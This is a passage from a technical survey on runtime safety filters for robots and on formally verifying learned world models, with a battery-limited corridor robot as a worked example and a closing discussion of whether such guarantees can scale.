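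Many families of interacting modules have no such grammar. Suppose the station serves n robots that take the dock first and n that take the cable first. Each pair of robots of different kinds has its own deadlock state, which connects to the state where the first robot has the dock and the state where the second has the cable. As n grows, the state graph becomes too densely connected to be built from pieces that meet at a fixed number of states. A simpler argument is enough for this family. Two deadlocked robots stay deadlocked however many others arrive, because none of the others can free the dock or the cable.

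## Checking one step ahead while the system runs

The methods so far have to deal with every state the system can get into, because AG EF H begins with "always". A system that checks its own recovery while it runs can drop that part. Before each action, a checker considers only the states to which this one action could lead:

for every possible outcome s′ of the proposed action, there is a recovery plan that leads from s′ to H.

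If the checker finds the plans, it allows the action and stores them. Otherwise it refuses the action, and the system follows the last stored plan. Engineers call such a checker, placed between a controller and the motors, a *safety filter*. The controller can be an unverified neural network.

Call a plan valid in a state if following it from there leads to H whatever the environment does. If the system starts with a valid plan, it has one at every later moment, by induction:

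1. When the checker allows an action, it has found a valid plan for every outcome, including the one that then occurs.
2. When the checker refuses, the system takes the next step of the stored plan. That plan led to H whatever happened, so the rest of it leads to H from the new state.
3. When the plan runs out, the system is in H. If some action keeps it there, "stay in H" is a valid plan.

Every run that the filter permits therefore stays in the recoverable set, so the system and its filter together satisfy AG EF H, even though nobody has computed the reachable set.

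Suppose the free corridor robot has such a filter and stands at (4, 6) with the stored plan "inward four times". Its controller proposes an outward move to (5, 5). Five inward moves lead home from there, so the filter allows the move and stores the five-move plan. The controller then proposes moving to (6, 4), where the charger is six moves away and the battery holds four units. The filter finds no plan and rejects the move, and the robot drives home. In general, the filter allows an outward move exactly when b ≥ x + 2, which is the guard we had to write by hand earlier.

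The filter searches for a plan from one known state at a time. This takes a query whose only quantifier is "there exists", or a single simulation if the recovery policy is fixed. For five robots that don't affect one another, the filter looks for five short plans per move, whereas an exhaustive search goes through 1,048,576 combined states. The filter has to repeat this work for as long as the system runs. If a search runs out of time, the filter refuses the move, so the proof still holds.

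### Disturbances, the home set and the deadline

The plan has to withstand every disturbance along the way, not only during the next action. In the corridor with gusts, five inward moves from (5, 5) are no longer a valid plan, because the filter has to assume that every move uses two units of charge. It therefore allows an outward move only when b ≥ 2x + 4, as the game algorithm did. The filter also needs an estimate of the system's current state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among a filter's requirements. If the sensor readings are consistent with several states, a single plan has to work from all of them.

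The plan must also end somewhere the system can remain. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup policy as one that reaches the home set within a fixed time and then keeps the system inside it. Without this requirement, a hovering drone with ten seconds of battery left would pass a five-move safety check with the plan "stand still for five moves".

Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, deliberately leave out the home set because it is hard to construct in surroundings the robot discovers as it goes. They simulate several fallback policies in parallel over a limited time and state that this alone does not establish safety after that time. Their guarantee for unlimited time applies only when the policies in the library have certified home sets.

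In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) show how a robot arm can follow a stored plan while it computes a plan for stopping. The arm uses *model predictive control*, which plans the next N steps at every time step and carries out only the first. Each plan must pass through a set S of states from which the arm can come to rest within 45 steps. In the simplest version, the plan ends in S. If the planner fails, the arm continues its last valid plan while a program computes a stopping plan from that plan's end state. A stopping plan exists because the end state lies in S. The arm stays safe provided that S really is an inner bound and that the program finishes before the arm reaches the end state.

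In simulation, computing a stopping plan took 1.71 milliseconds on average, and all but one of 423 computations finished within the 5-millisecond time step. On a real six-joint arm with 10-millisecond steps, 8% of the planning cycles took longer than one step. Lunardi and colleagues expect a compiled program to fix this.

Occasional overruns are tolerable if the system can continue the stored plan. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) reports that this takes 0.08 to 0.13 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12 to 35 milliseconds for solving a new planning problem. Commands also take effect late, so the filter has to check the state the system will be in when an action starts to work. *Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (2026) describes a drone filter that predicts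 the state at the middle of the range of possible delays and continues the last certified plan if a new check fails.

### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* checks and corrects a proposed action by solving one optimisation problem. It searches for the action closest to the proposed one after which some plan can still reach the home set, so a proposed action that already meets this condition passes unchanged. According to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the home set can be small and simple, such as a region where a basic controller can hold the system, because planning extends the guarantee to every state from which the system can reach that region within the planning horizon. *Model predictive shielding* is a variant that needs less computation because it simulates a fixed recovery policy instead of solving an optimisation problem.

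The moves a filter allows depend heavily on the recovery plans it checks. Suppose the corridor has a second charger at cell 10, and H includes both chargers. A filter that checks only the plan "drive back to cell 0" still stops the robot at cell 5. If it also checks "drive on to cell 10", it allows the move from (5, 5) to (6, 4), because the robot can then recover by continuing four more cells to the second charger.

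Kim, Menon and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot in a narrow hallway, where an obstacle twice as fast as the robot repeatedly sweeps through. The robot can safely stay in a side pocket or the goal area. Model predictive shielding checks only plans that switch to the retreat after one time step, so the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. Gatekeeper also tries later switches. It keeps the latest valid switch time and counts down to it, so it doesn't need a new search at every step. With gatekeeper, the robot retreated once and then reached the goal, and the filter left the main controller in charge on 87.5% of the steps, compared with 55.3% for shielding. These are averages over only five trials, but the mechanism is clear, and gatekeeper accepts every state that shielding accepts.

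Long recovery plans take a long time to simulate. Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, shorten the simulation by storing regions around recovery trajectories that the filter has already certified. A new plan then only has to reach one of these regions, from which the system can follow a chain of earlier regions home. In the corridor, once the filter has verified that the robot can get home from cell 4 with at least four units, a check at cell 5 needs to look only one move ahead. Uzun and Daş prove that the recovery policy never leaves the stored regions and gets home from each of them in bounded time, though the trip can take longer than any single prediction covers. In their simulation, a quadrotor completed its task with a shorter prediction than the standard method needs.

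These proofs assume an exact model, and using learned parts in the filter weakens the guarantee further. In the tests of Lunardi and colleagues, a neural network represents S, the optimiser runs a single iteration per step, and the program can violate the network's condition. Their best controller failed in less than 2% of 400 simulated tasks once they shrank S by more than 30%. A simpler controller that requires every plan to end at rest never failed, but its tracking cost was always more than 30% above the optimum, against 15 to 18% for the learned versions. Where a failure can't be undone, the simpler controller seems the better choice.

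*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned filter on a real car with a human driver. The filter, which uses a neural value function, corrected the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians and slowed the car before bends, and the car stayed on the track throughout. In the paper's comparison of networks, however, the failure rate was still 0.08 after longer training, so the filter is useful but doesn't prove that the system is safe.

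### Solving for every state on board

A robot can recompute the whole Hamilton–Jacobi value function (the worst-case score from the section on games) while it drives, instead of checking one state. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, do this on a grid for models with up to four variables. A change in the wind or the road's friction makes an offline solution out of date, but theirs can adjust within a fraction of a second. Their method also allows for a worst-case disturbance, which the filters above do not.

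| Method | State variables | Time per decision or solve | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper with parallel search (Kim, Menon and colleagues) | 4 | 1.30 ms | simulation |
| The same, car on a highway | 8 | 2.97 ms | simulation |
| Stopping plan for an arm (Lunardi and colleagues) | 8 | 1.71 ms | simulation |
| Learned value function (Dallas and colleagues) | 8 | about 3 ms | car with an Intel Xeon processor |
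| Grid solver, 51 points per axis (Weekly and Bayen) | 3 | 8.9 ms (112 Hz) | workstation GPU, RTX 4000 Ada |
| The same | 3 | 28.9 ms (35 Hz) | embedded GPU, Jetson AGX Thor |
| Grid solver, 31 points per axis | 4 | 16.4 ms (61 Hz) | workstation GPU, RTX 4000 Ada |
| The same | 4 | 53.9 ms (19 Hz) | embedded GPU, Jetson AGX Thor |

Four variables are the limit, because a four-variable solve with 51 grid points per axis already takes 0.22 seconds on the workstation GPU. With 31 points per axis, the grid points are a full metre apart over a 30-metre range.

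Accuracy is also a concern. On a four-variable pursuit problem, Weekly and Bayen computed an unsafe set over 7% smaller than an established solver's. The difference came from how the programs handled the grid's edges and a smoothing term, and it shrank to 0.6% or less once both used the same settings. If the unsafe set is too small, a filter could treat unsafe states as safe, so it would need a margin well beyond the thin uncertain band that they attribute to lower-precision arithmetic. They leave testing the solver as a safety filter to future work.

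### The price

A filter guarantees that the system can get home, but not that it will finish its work. If the corridor robot's job is in cell 8, the filter sends the robot back at (5, 5). The robot then recharges, sets out again and turns back at the same place, and this repeats forever. None of the checks along the way shows that the job is impossible with this battery.

The robot may also freeze. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) points out that a filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible can stop a robot heading towards an obstacle, when a small detour would have got it past. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says evaluators should report frequent unnecessary stops, along with delays and false alarms. In the example of the corridor with the second charger, a poor choice of plans caused such stops.

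The filter's guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. On the carpet from the first section, the filtered robot is stranded at (3, 4) just like the guarded one, because measuring the charge after every move corrects only for past errors. A robot that notices the higher use after its first move and updates its model would turn round at (2, 6) and get home. But the induction assumes that the model stays the same, and an update or a newly detected obstacle can invalidate the stored plan. If the robot first notices the higher use at (3, 4), it has no plan left that gets it home.

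The filter also doesn't help if it shares a faulty camera with the controller, since both then act on the same false picture. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a robot that uses a large AI model to plan its tasks. Without any injected faults, only 48 of the model's 1,938 plans with an irreversible action included a sensing step beforehand. The paper's checker requires a sensing step whenever the evidence is inconclusive. It let no hazardous action through in 21,000 trials with sound observations, a condition the proof also needs. The checker's fallback is a certified hold, which protects the robot but cannot recover a load that has fallen to the ground, because none of the robot's skills can pick it up.

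### Dividing the work with design-time checks

A filter still needs some of the earlier checks, since without them verification would come too late to change the design. Somebody has to prove at design time that the system can remain in H and that a plan will be ready before each deadline. An inner bound on the recoverable set, computed in advance by any of the earlier methods, can serve as the target for the plans and make them much shorter. Weekly and Bayen suggest using their solver's result in a predictive filter in this way.

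A design-time check can also determine whether the filtered system can do its job. Searching the corridor robot's 16 reachable states shows that the robot never gets past cell 5, so the buyer knows to order a battery of at least 16 units for the job in cell 8. When the model is too large to search this way, simulation is acceptable, because a missed case leads to an unfinished job rather than a lost robot. The filter accounts for conditions the designer could not know, such as today's wind or the charge left in the battery.

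## Learned world models: what size has been checked and what the guarantee covers

The filters in the previous section check plans against a model. The corridor robot's model takes a few lines to write, but nobody can write down equations for an open bag of sweets in a robot's gripper. Engineers can instead train the model on recordings of the robot at work. A *learned world model* set up for safety checks usually has three parts, all neural networks:

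1. An *encoder* turns an observation, such as two camera images and the arm's joint angles, into a list of numbers called the *latent state* z.
2. A *transition network* takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state.
3. A *classifier* gives each latent state a number ℓ(z), which is negative if the state counts as a failure.

Training adjusts the first two networks until their predictions match what the cameras record next. The classifier learns from images labelled by people. A program can simulate a sequence of actions without moving the robot by applying the transition network repeatedly. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used such a model to keep a robot arm from spilling sweets. A recoverability check would need another classifier h, trained on images of home states, and H would be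 the set of latent states where h(z) > 0.

Size is the most obvious obstacle to checking such a model. In the simulations of Nakamura and colleagues, the latent state has 544 numbers. Even the coarsest possible grid, which splits each number's range in two, has 2⁵⁴⁴ boxes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶³. On the real arm, the latent state has 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers.

The model also lacks the structure that makes some large models tractable. Decision diagrams and modular proofs depend on each variable interacting with only a few others, as in the hand-written models. In a learned model, any latent number may depend on the whole image, and the transition network mixes all the latent numbers at every step.

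The home set contains every latent state the classifier accepts, which can include states that no camera image would produce. Nakamura and colleagues start their imagined runs from encoded real observations and, in one experiment, stop them after 25 steps, to keep the latent state from drifting too far from the training data. Drift is a particular problem for recovery, because a search for any way home can use a route that exists only in the model.

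*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define a failure set with a single image. A state counts as a failure if its encoding is similar enough to that of the image. The method sets the threshold on labelled pairs so that the test detects at least a chosen share of true failures. A photograph of a robot at its dock could define a home set in the same way, but the threshold would then have to limit how often the test wrongly classifies other states as home.

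### Bounding a small network

Formal methods can analyze a network if the input varies only within a small box. A common type of network consists of weighted sums and the function ReLU(v) = max(v, 0). *Interval bound propagation* passes a range of values through each of these operations. Suppose a network computes the charge that one move uses as ReLU(b) − ReLU(b − 1), with b between 2 and 4. The first term lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3, so the method gives a range of −1 to 3 for the difference, although it is always 1.

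*Linear bound propagation* instead bounds each value from below and above by linear functions of the input. In the example the two terms are b and b − 1, so b cancels and the bound is exact. The bounds loosen only at a ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative. If v lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(v) lies between 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5, a gap of 0.5. Cutting the range at v = 0 closes the gap, so splitting the input box tightens the result, as it did for flowpipes.

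*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies such bounds to controllers that steer by camera. The camera is the only learned part of the world model. One network generates the 96 × 96 image that the camera would show in a given state, a second network chooses an action from that image, and known equations then give the next state. Going by the layer sizes, the image network has about 31,000 parameters and the controller about 37,000. Of the four test systems, the car on a hill and the pendulum have two state variables, and the pole balanced on a cart and the braking car have four.

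Every check covers 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds for the pole and two seconds for the braking car. Within those steps, the hill car must reach the hilltop and the pendulum must bring its angle down to 0.15. Both requirements are k-step recovery under a fixed policy, so an outer bound is enough to confirm them. But the tool keeps a separate box for each time step, and it can confirm an arrival only if the whole box lies in the goal at a single step. Starting states that pass through the goal at different steps therefore have to go into different starting boxes.

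Geng and colleagues compared four bounding tools on ten starting boxes per system. The last two columns give the average width of each tool's bounds on the safety margin, so narrower is better.

| Tool | Time per box | Width, pole | Width, braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.07–0.13 s | 0.695 | 1.960 |
| LiRPA (fast linear bounds) | 0.8–1.9 s | 0.013 | 0.624 |
| CROWN (slower linear bounds) | 53–98 s | 0.010 | 0.231 |
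| StarV (sets described by linear constraints) | 149–894 s | 0.010 | 0.205 |

Covering a whole set of starting states takes thousands of boxes, so LiRPA was used. With a limit of 400 seconds for systems with two variables and 800 for those with four, it left 1% of starting states undecided for the hill car, 4% for the pendulum, 8% for the pole and 56% for the braking car. The sets were small, and the equations of motion were given.

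The choice of cuts had a large effect on how much was left undecided. Cutting along the variable that most affects the outcome left 63% undecided on the pole system. The cart's velocity hardly affects whether the pole stays up, so this rule almost never cut along it, but the velocity moves the cart, which changes the later images and therefore the controller's later actions. Geng and colleagues propose trying each possible cut, simulating one run from the centre of each half, and picking the cut for which the controller's actions differ most. The simulations only decide where to cut, and every verdict still comes from the sound bounds.

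Randomness in the model also makes bounds much looser. Generative image models usually take a random vector along with the state, and a sound check has to cover all of that vector's values. With such a model in place of the drawing network, the bound for the pole was 0.963 wide instead of 0.014. Video models that sample their predictions at random would have the same problem. Geng and colleagues removed the random input, which makes the check far easier. But their network draws exactly one image per state, so a proof about it doesn't cover a change in the light or the background.

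### Bounding learned dynamics

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, also bound networks that predict motion. Their main task is pushing a T-shaped block. The state has five numbers, which give the block's position and angle and the pusher's position. The network that predicts the next state has three layers of 96 units, or about 20,000 parameters. For a quadrotor, a network with two layers of 64 units predicts only the position. Another network of the same size turns velocity commands into thrust and torque, and the known 12-variable equations are then used to compute how these move the drone.

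Their tool represents the reachable set as a linear function of the starting state plus an error interval. It keeps this form when it passes from an equation to a network and back, which preserves relations between variables. Earlier tools typically converted the set to a box at that point and lost those relations. In a test on 128 random starting boxes and ten time steps, the tool produced slightly looser sets than a standard CROWN computation but ran about 100 times as fast, on a single graphics card.

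That is fast enough for planning. The planner draws many candidate action sequences, computes a reachable set for each, and penalises those whose sets touch a forbidden region. On a real robot arm, it replanned about ten times a second. The penalty is only one term in the planner's score, so the best-scoring plan may still have a nonzero penalty. A reviewer should check that the chosen plan's penalty is zero, since otherwise the reachable set does not prove that the plan is safe.

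The same computation can certify recovery. If the last reachable set of a plan lies inside H, the plan brings every state in the starting box into H under the learned model. Shen and Chou did not test this, because their planner treats the goal as a cost to reduce.

Adding the size of the reachable set to the training loss can make a network easier to bound. Networks trained this way lost a little accuracy, but their reachable sets became much tighter. This may matter more for scaling than computing bounds faster, since training only for accuracy does nothing to make a network easier to verify.

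Shen and Chou's largest example has 72 state variables and models six quadrotors flying apart while spring-like forces pull them towards the centre of the group. The tool took 0.2 seconds to bound 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, and its bounds on the position variables were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. But Shen and Chou describe this system by its mechanics and mention no learned model of it, so the example does not show that the tool can handle learned dynamics with 72 variables.

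Long horizons remain difficult. When the horizon for the quadrotor with its learned controller was extended to five times the original length, the reachable sets of 42% of the runs grew without limit, and the median volume of the others was 18.6 times the sampled estimate. Splitting the starting box into eight lowered these figures to 24% and 6.2 times. The paper also lists contact between objects as an open problem for the method. A pushing task involves frequent contact, and the learned model replaces each sudden contact with a smooth approximation.

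### Reinforcement learning in the latent space

Nakamura and colleagues work with far larger states, and they gave up exact answers to do so. They start from the equation

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) },

where f is the transition network. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ on the best run that the robot can make from z, so it is negative if failure is unavoidable. The equation is the step-by-step form of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for staying in a region, without an opponent. They call an exact solution intractable because of the latent state's size, and train a network to approximate V by reinforcement learning on imagined runs.

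For the training to settle on one answer, they add a discount factor γ below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }.

The discount shifts the boundary of the safe set. If ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps ahead and −1 from then on, the equation gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, V is positive when n is 7 or more, so the state is wrongly classified as safe. With γ = 0.99, this happens only when n is 69 or more. For recovery, we would replace min with max and ℓ with h, and a state n steps from home would get the value 2γⁿ − 1. A distant home would then be wrongly classified as unreachable, but this error only makes the robot turn back early. Nakamura and colleagues have the filter intervene when V falls below 0.3 or 0.4, which partly offsets the problem.

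The first test of the method used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid solver supplies a reference answer. Working from images, the filter wrongly rated 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states from which it could be avoided. In a second simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the other runs.

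The model for the real arm was trained on 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. A deliberately bad policy, which lifts the open bag by its closed end, spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked for bags of the same brand in other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two M&M's bags, which are made of stiffer material. The encoder probably recognised these as bags of sweets, but the transition network had been trained only on the motion of soft bags.

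### When the model imagines a way out

Gaps in the training data can make a filter either too strict or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's model without any right turns, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. A model that lacks some of the robot's options underestimates what the robot can do, so it errs on the safe side. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error. The model's training data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place. A recoverability check would count such a jump as a recovery.

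The filter treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks each predict the next latent state, and if they disagree by more than a threshold, the filter treats the move like a spill. The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out runs to choose a limit that new runs of the same kind will respect with a chosen probability. This guarantees that the filter recognises most familiar moves as familiar. It does not limit how many of the dangerous, unfamiliar moves the filter also accepts as familiar.

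Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case in which a filter that relies on disagreement among networks missed a prediction error. A simulated car drove onto a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. All the networks made the same wrong prediction, so they hardly disagreed, and the car hit the obstacle. Another filter, which adjusts its threshold by comparing the value network's output with its training target, also failed because both came from the same wrong model.

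Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. The filter draws a ball around each new prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest value of V it finds in the ball. On the slippery patch, the errors rose at once, the ball grew, and the car turned away in time.

They then replayed recorded throws on a real arm, which had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten frames late, their filter saved twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with similar delays, the method of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it often stopped the arm before it finished the task. Their filter takes about 40 milliseconds per decision, roughly twice as long as the others.

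Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee, but they prove a limit on how often the true error exceeds the radius of the ball. With their settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that this happens in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of a run's T steps, which is 62% for a run of 100 steps. The theorem does not identify those steps, so they could include the one on which the tomato flies out. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal note that this can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

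As with the corridor robot on the carpet, the warning can also come too late, because the filter detects an error only after it has happened.

### Three kinds of guarantee

When somebody says that a learned world model has been verified, the claim can concern:

- *a network:* for every input in some box, the network's output lies within computed limits;
- *the model's own dynamics:* every run that the learned model can produce from the starting states, under the given plan or controller, stays within computed sets up to the horizon;
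- *the world:* the physical system also does what the proof says.

A proof about a value network alone is of the first kind. It applies to the dynamics only if someone also proves that the value network fits the transition network in every relevant state.

| Work | A network | The model's own dynamics | The world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | proved bounds | proved for 20 steps | trajectories compared on simulated images, from 20 starting states |
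| Shen and Chou | proved bounds | proved up to the planning horizon | simulated tests and a hardware demonstration |
| Nakamura and colleagues | none | compared with a grid solution for a three-variable car | 15 runs per policy on a robot |
| Seo and colleagues | statistical threshold for familiar moves | none | robot tests |
| Cao and Bansal | none | none | statistical limit on how often errors exceed a radius |

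A guarantee about the model applies to the real system only if the model's error is bounded. Suppose each prediction is off by at most e, and one step multiplies the difference between two states by at most L. After n steps the model can be off by up to e(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). With e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, this bound is 0.57 after 20 steps and almost 1,400 after 100. A recovery policy that measures the state and corrects its course can keep L below 1, and the total error then never exceeds e/(1 − L).

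Given a limit e on the model's error, a verifier can treat the error as a disturbance and prove recovery for every disturbance up to e. But e has to hold in every state the system passes through while recovering, and no finite set of recordings can prove that it does. Geng and colleagues and Shen and Chou both suggest statistical limits instead. The reliability of these limits depends on how closely the recordings match the situation at hand, and most recordings contain few emergencies.

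### The dispute over scale

The networks with formal bounds in this section have about 5,000 to 40,000 parameters each. The image encoder in the sweets experiment has 14 million. Google DeepMind's Genie, which turns an image into a playable scene, had 11 billion in 2024, over 500,000 times as many as the pushing network. But the number of inputs that vary is a greater obstacle than the number of parameters. Geng and colleagues could check a network that produces 9,216 pixels because two numbers determine the whole image. Splitting works in two or four dimensions but is infeasible in 544.

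Supporters of guaranteed safe AI and of verifiable world models expect to close this gap by abstraction, by composing proofs from parts, and by having AI systems write the proofs. Work by Geng and colleagues gives some support for abstraction. They trained the drawing network to produce images that match the real ones in the action they lead to, not only in their pixels. On the hill car, this made the images slightly less accurate but reduced the distance between simulated and reference trajectories from 3.05% of the state's range to 0.07%. So a small model can replace a rich one if it gets right the few things that affect behaviour. Here, however, the equations of motion were known, and somebody had already identified the two variables that matter.

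A proof can be built from parts only if the model has separate parts, and a model trained as one piece on raw video has none. Its designers would have to train separate models for, say, the arm and the bag, and limit how they interact. AI-written proofs look more promising, because a checker can verify a certificate however it was found. But if a network violates the required property on some inputs, no prover can show that the property holds on all of them. Training for small reachable sets, as Shen and Chou do, addresses that problem directly.

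All three ideas concern the first two kinds of guarantee. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson disputes the third, arguing that no adequate model of the relevant world will exist. The M&M's bags and the slippery patch are small examples of this problem. In both cases the filter would have been wrong even if its value function had solved the equation exactly.

One answer is that the model doesn't have to be accurate if it allows for a wide enough range of outcomes, as the corridor model did by letting every move use one or two units of charge. This is convincing where someone can measure the worst case, as with friction on a warehouse floor or the drain on a battery. It is much weaker for an AI system whose actions work through people, since nobody knows how much to allow for. It also works only with a fixed recovery policy, since a wider model contains more recovery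 routes that don't exist in reality.

Dickson's objection therefore gets stronger as a system's environment becomes less like one that people built and can measure. The third guarantee depends mostly on careful measurement and generous margins for a warehouse robot, but for a general-purpose agent on the open internet, no one can currently state the error limit e for any model.
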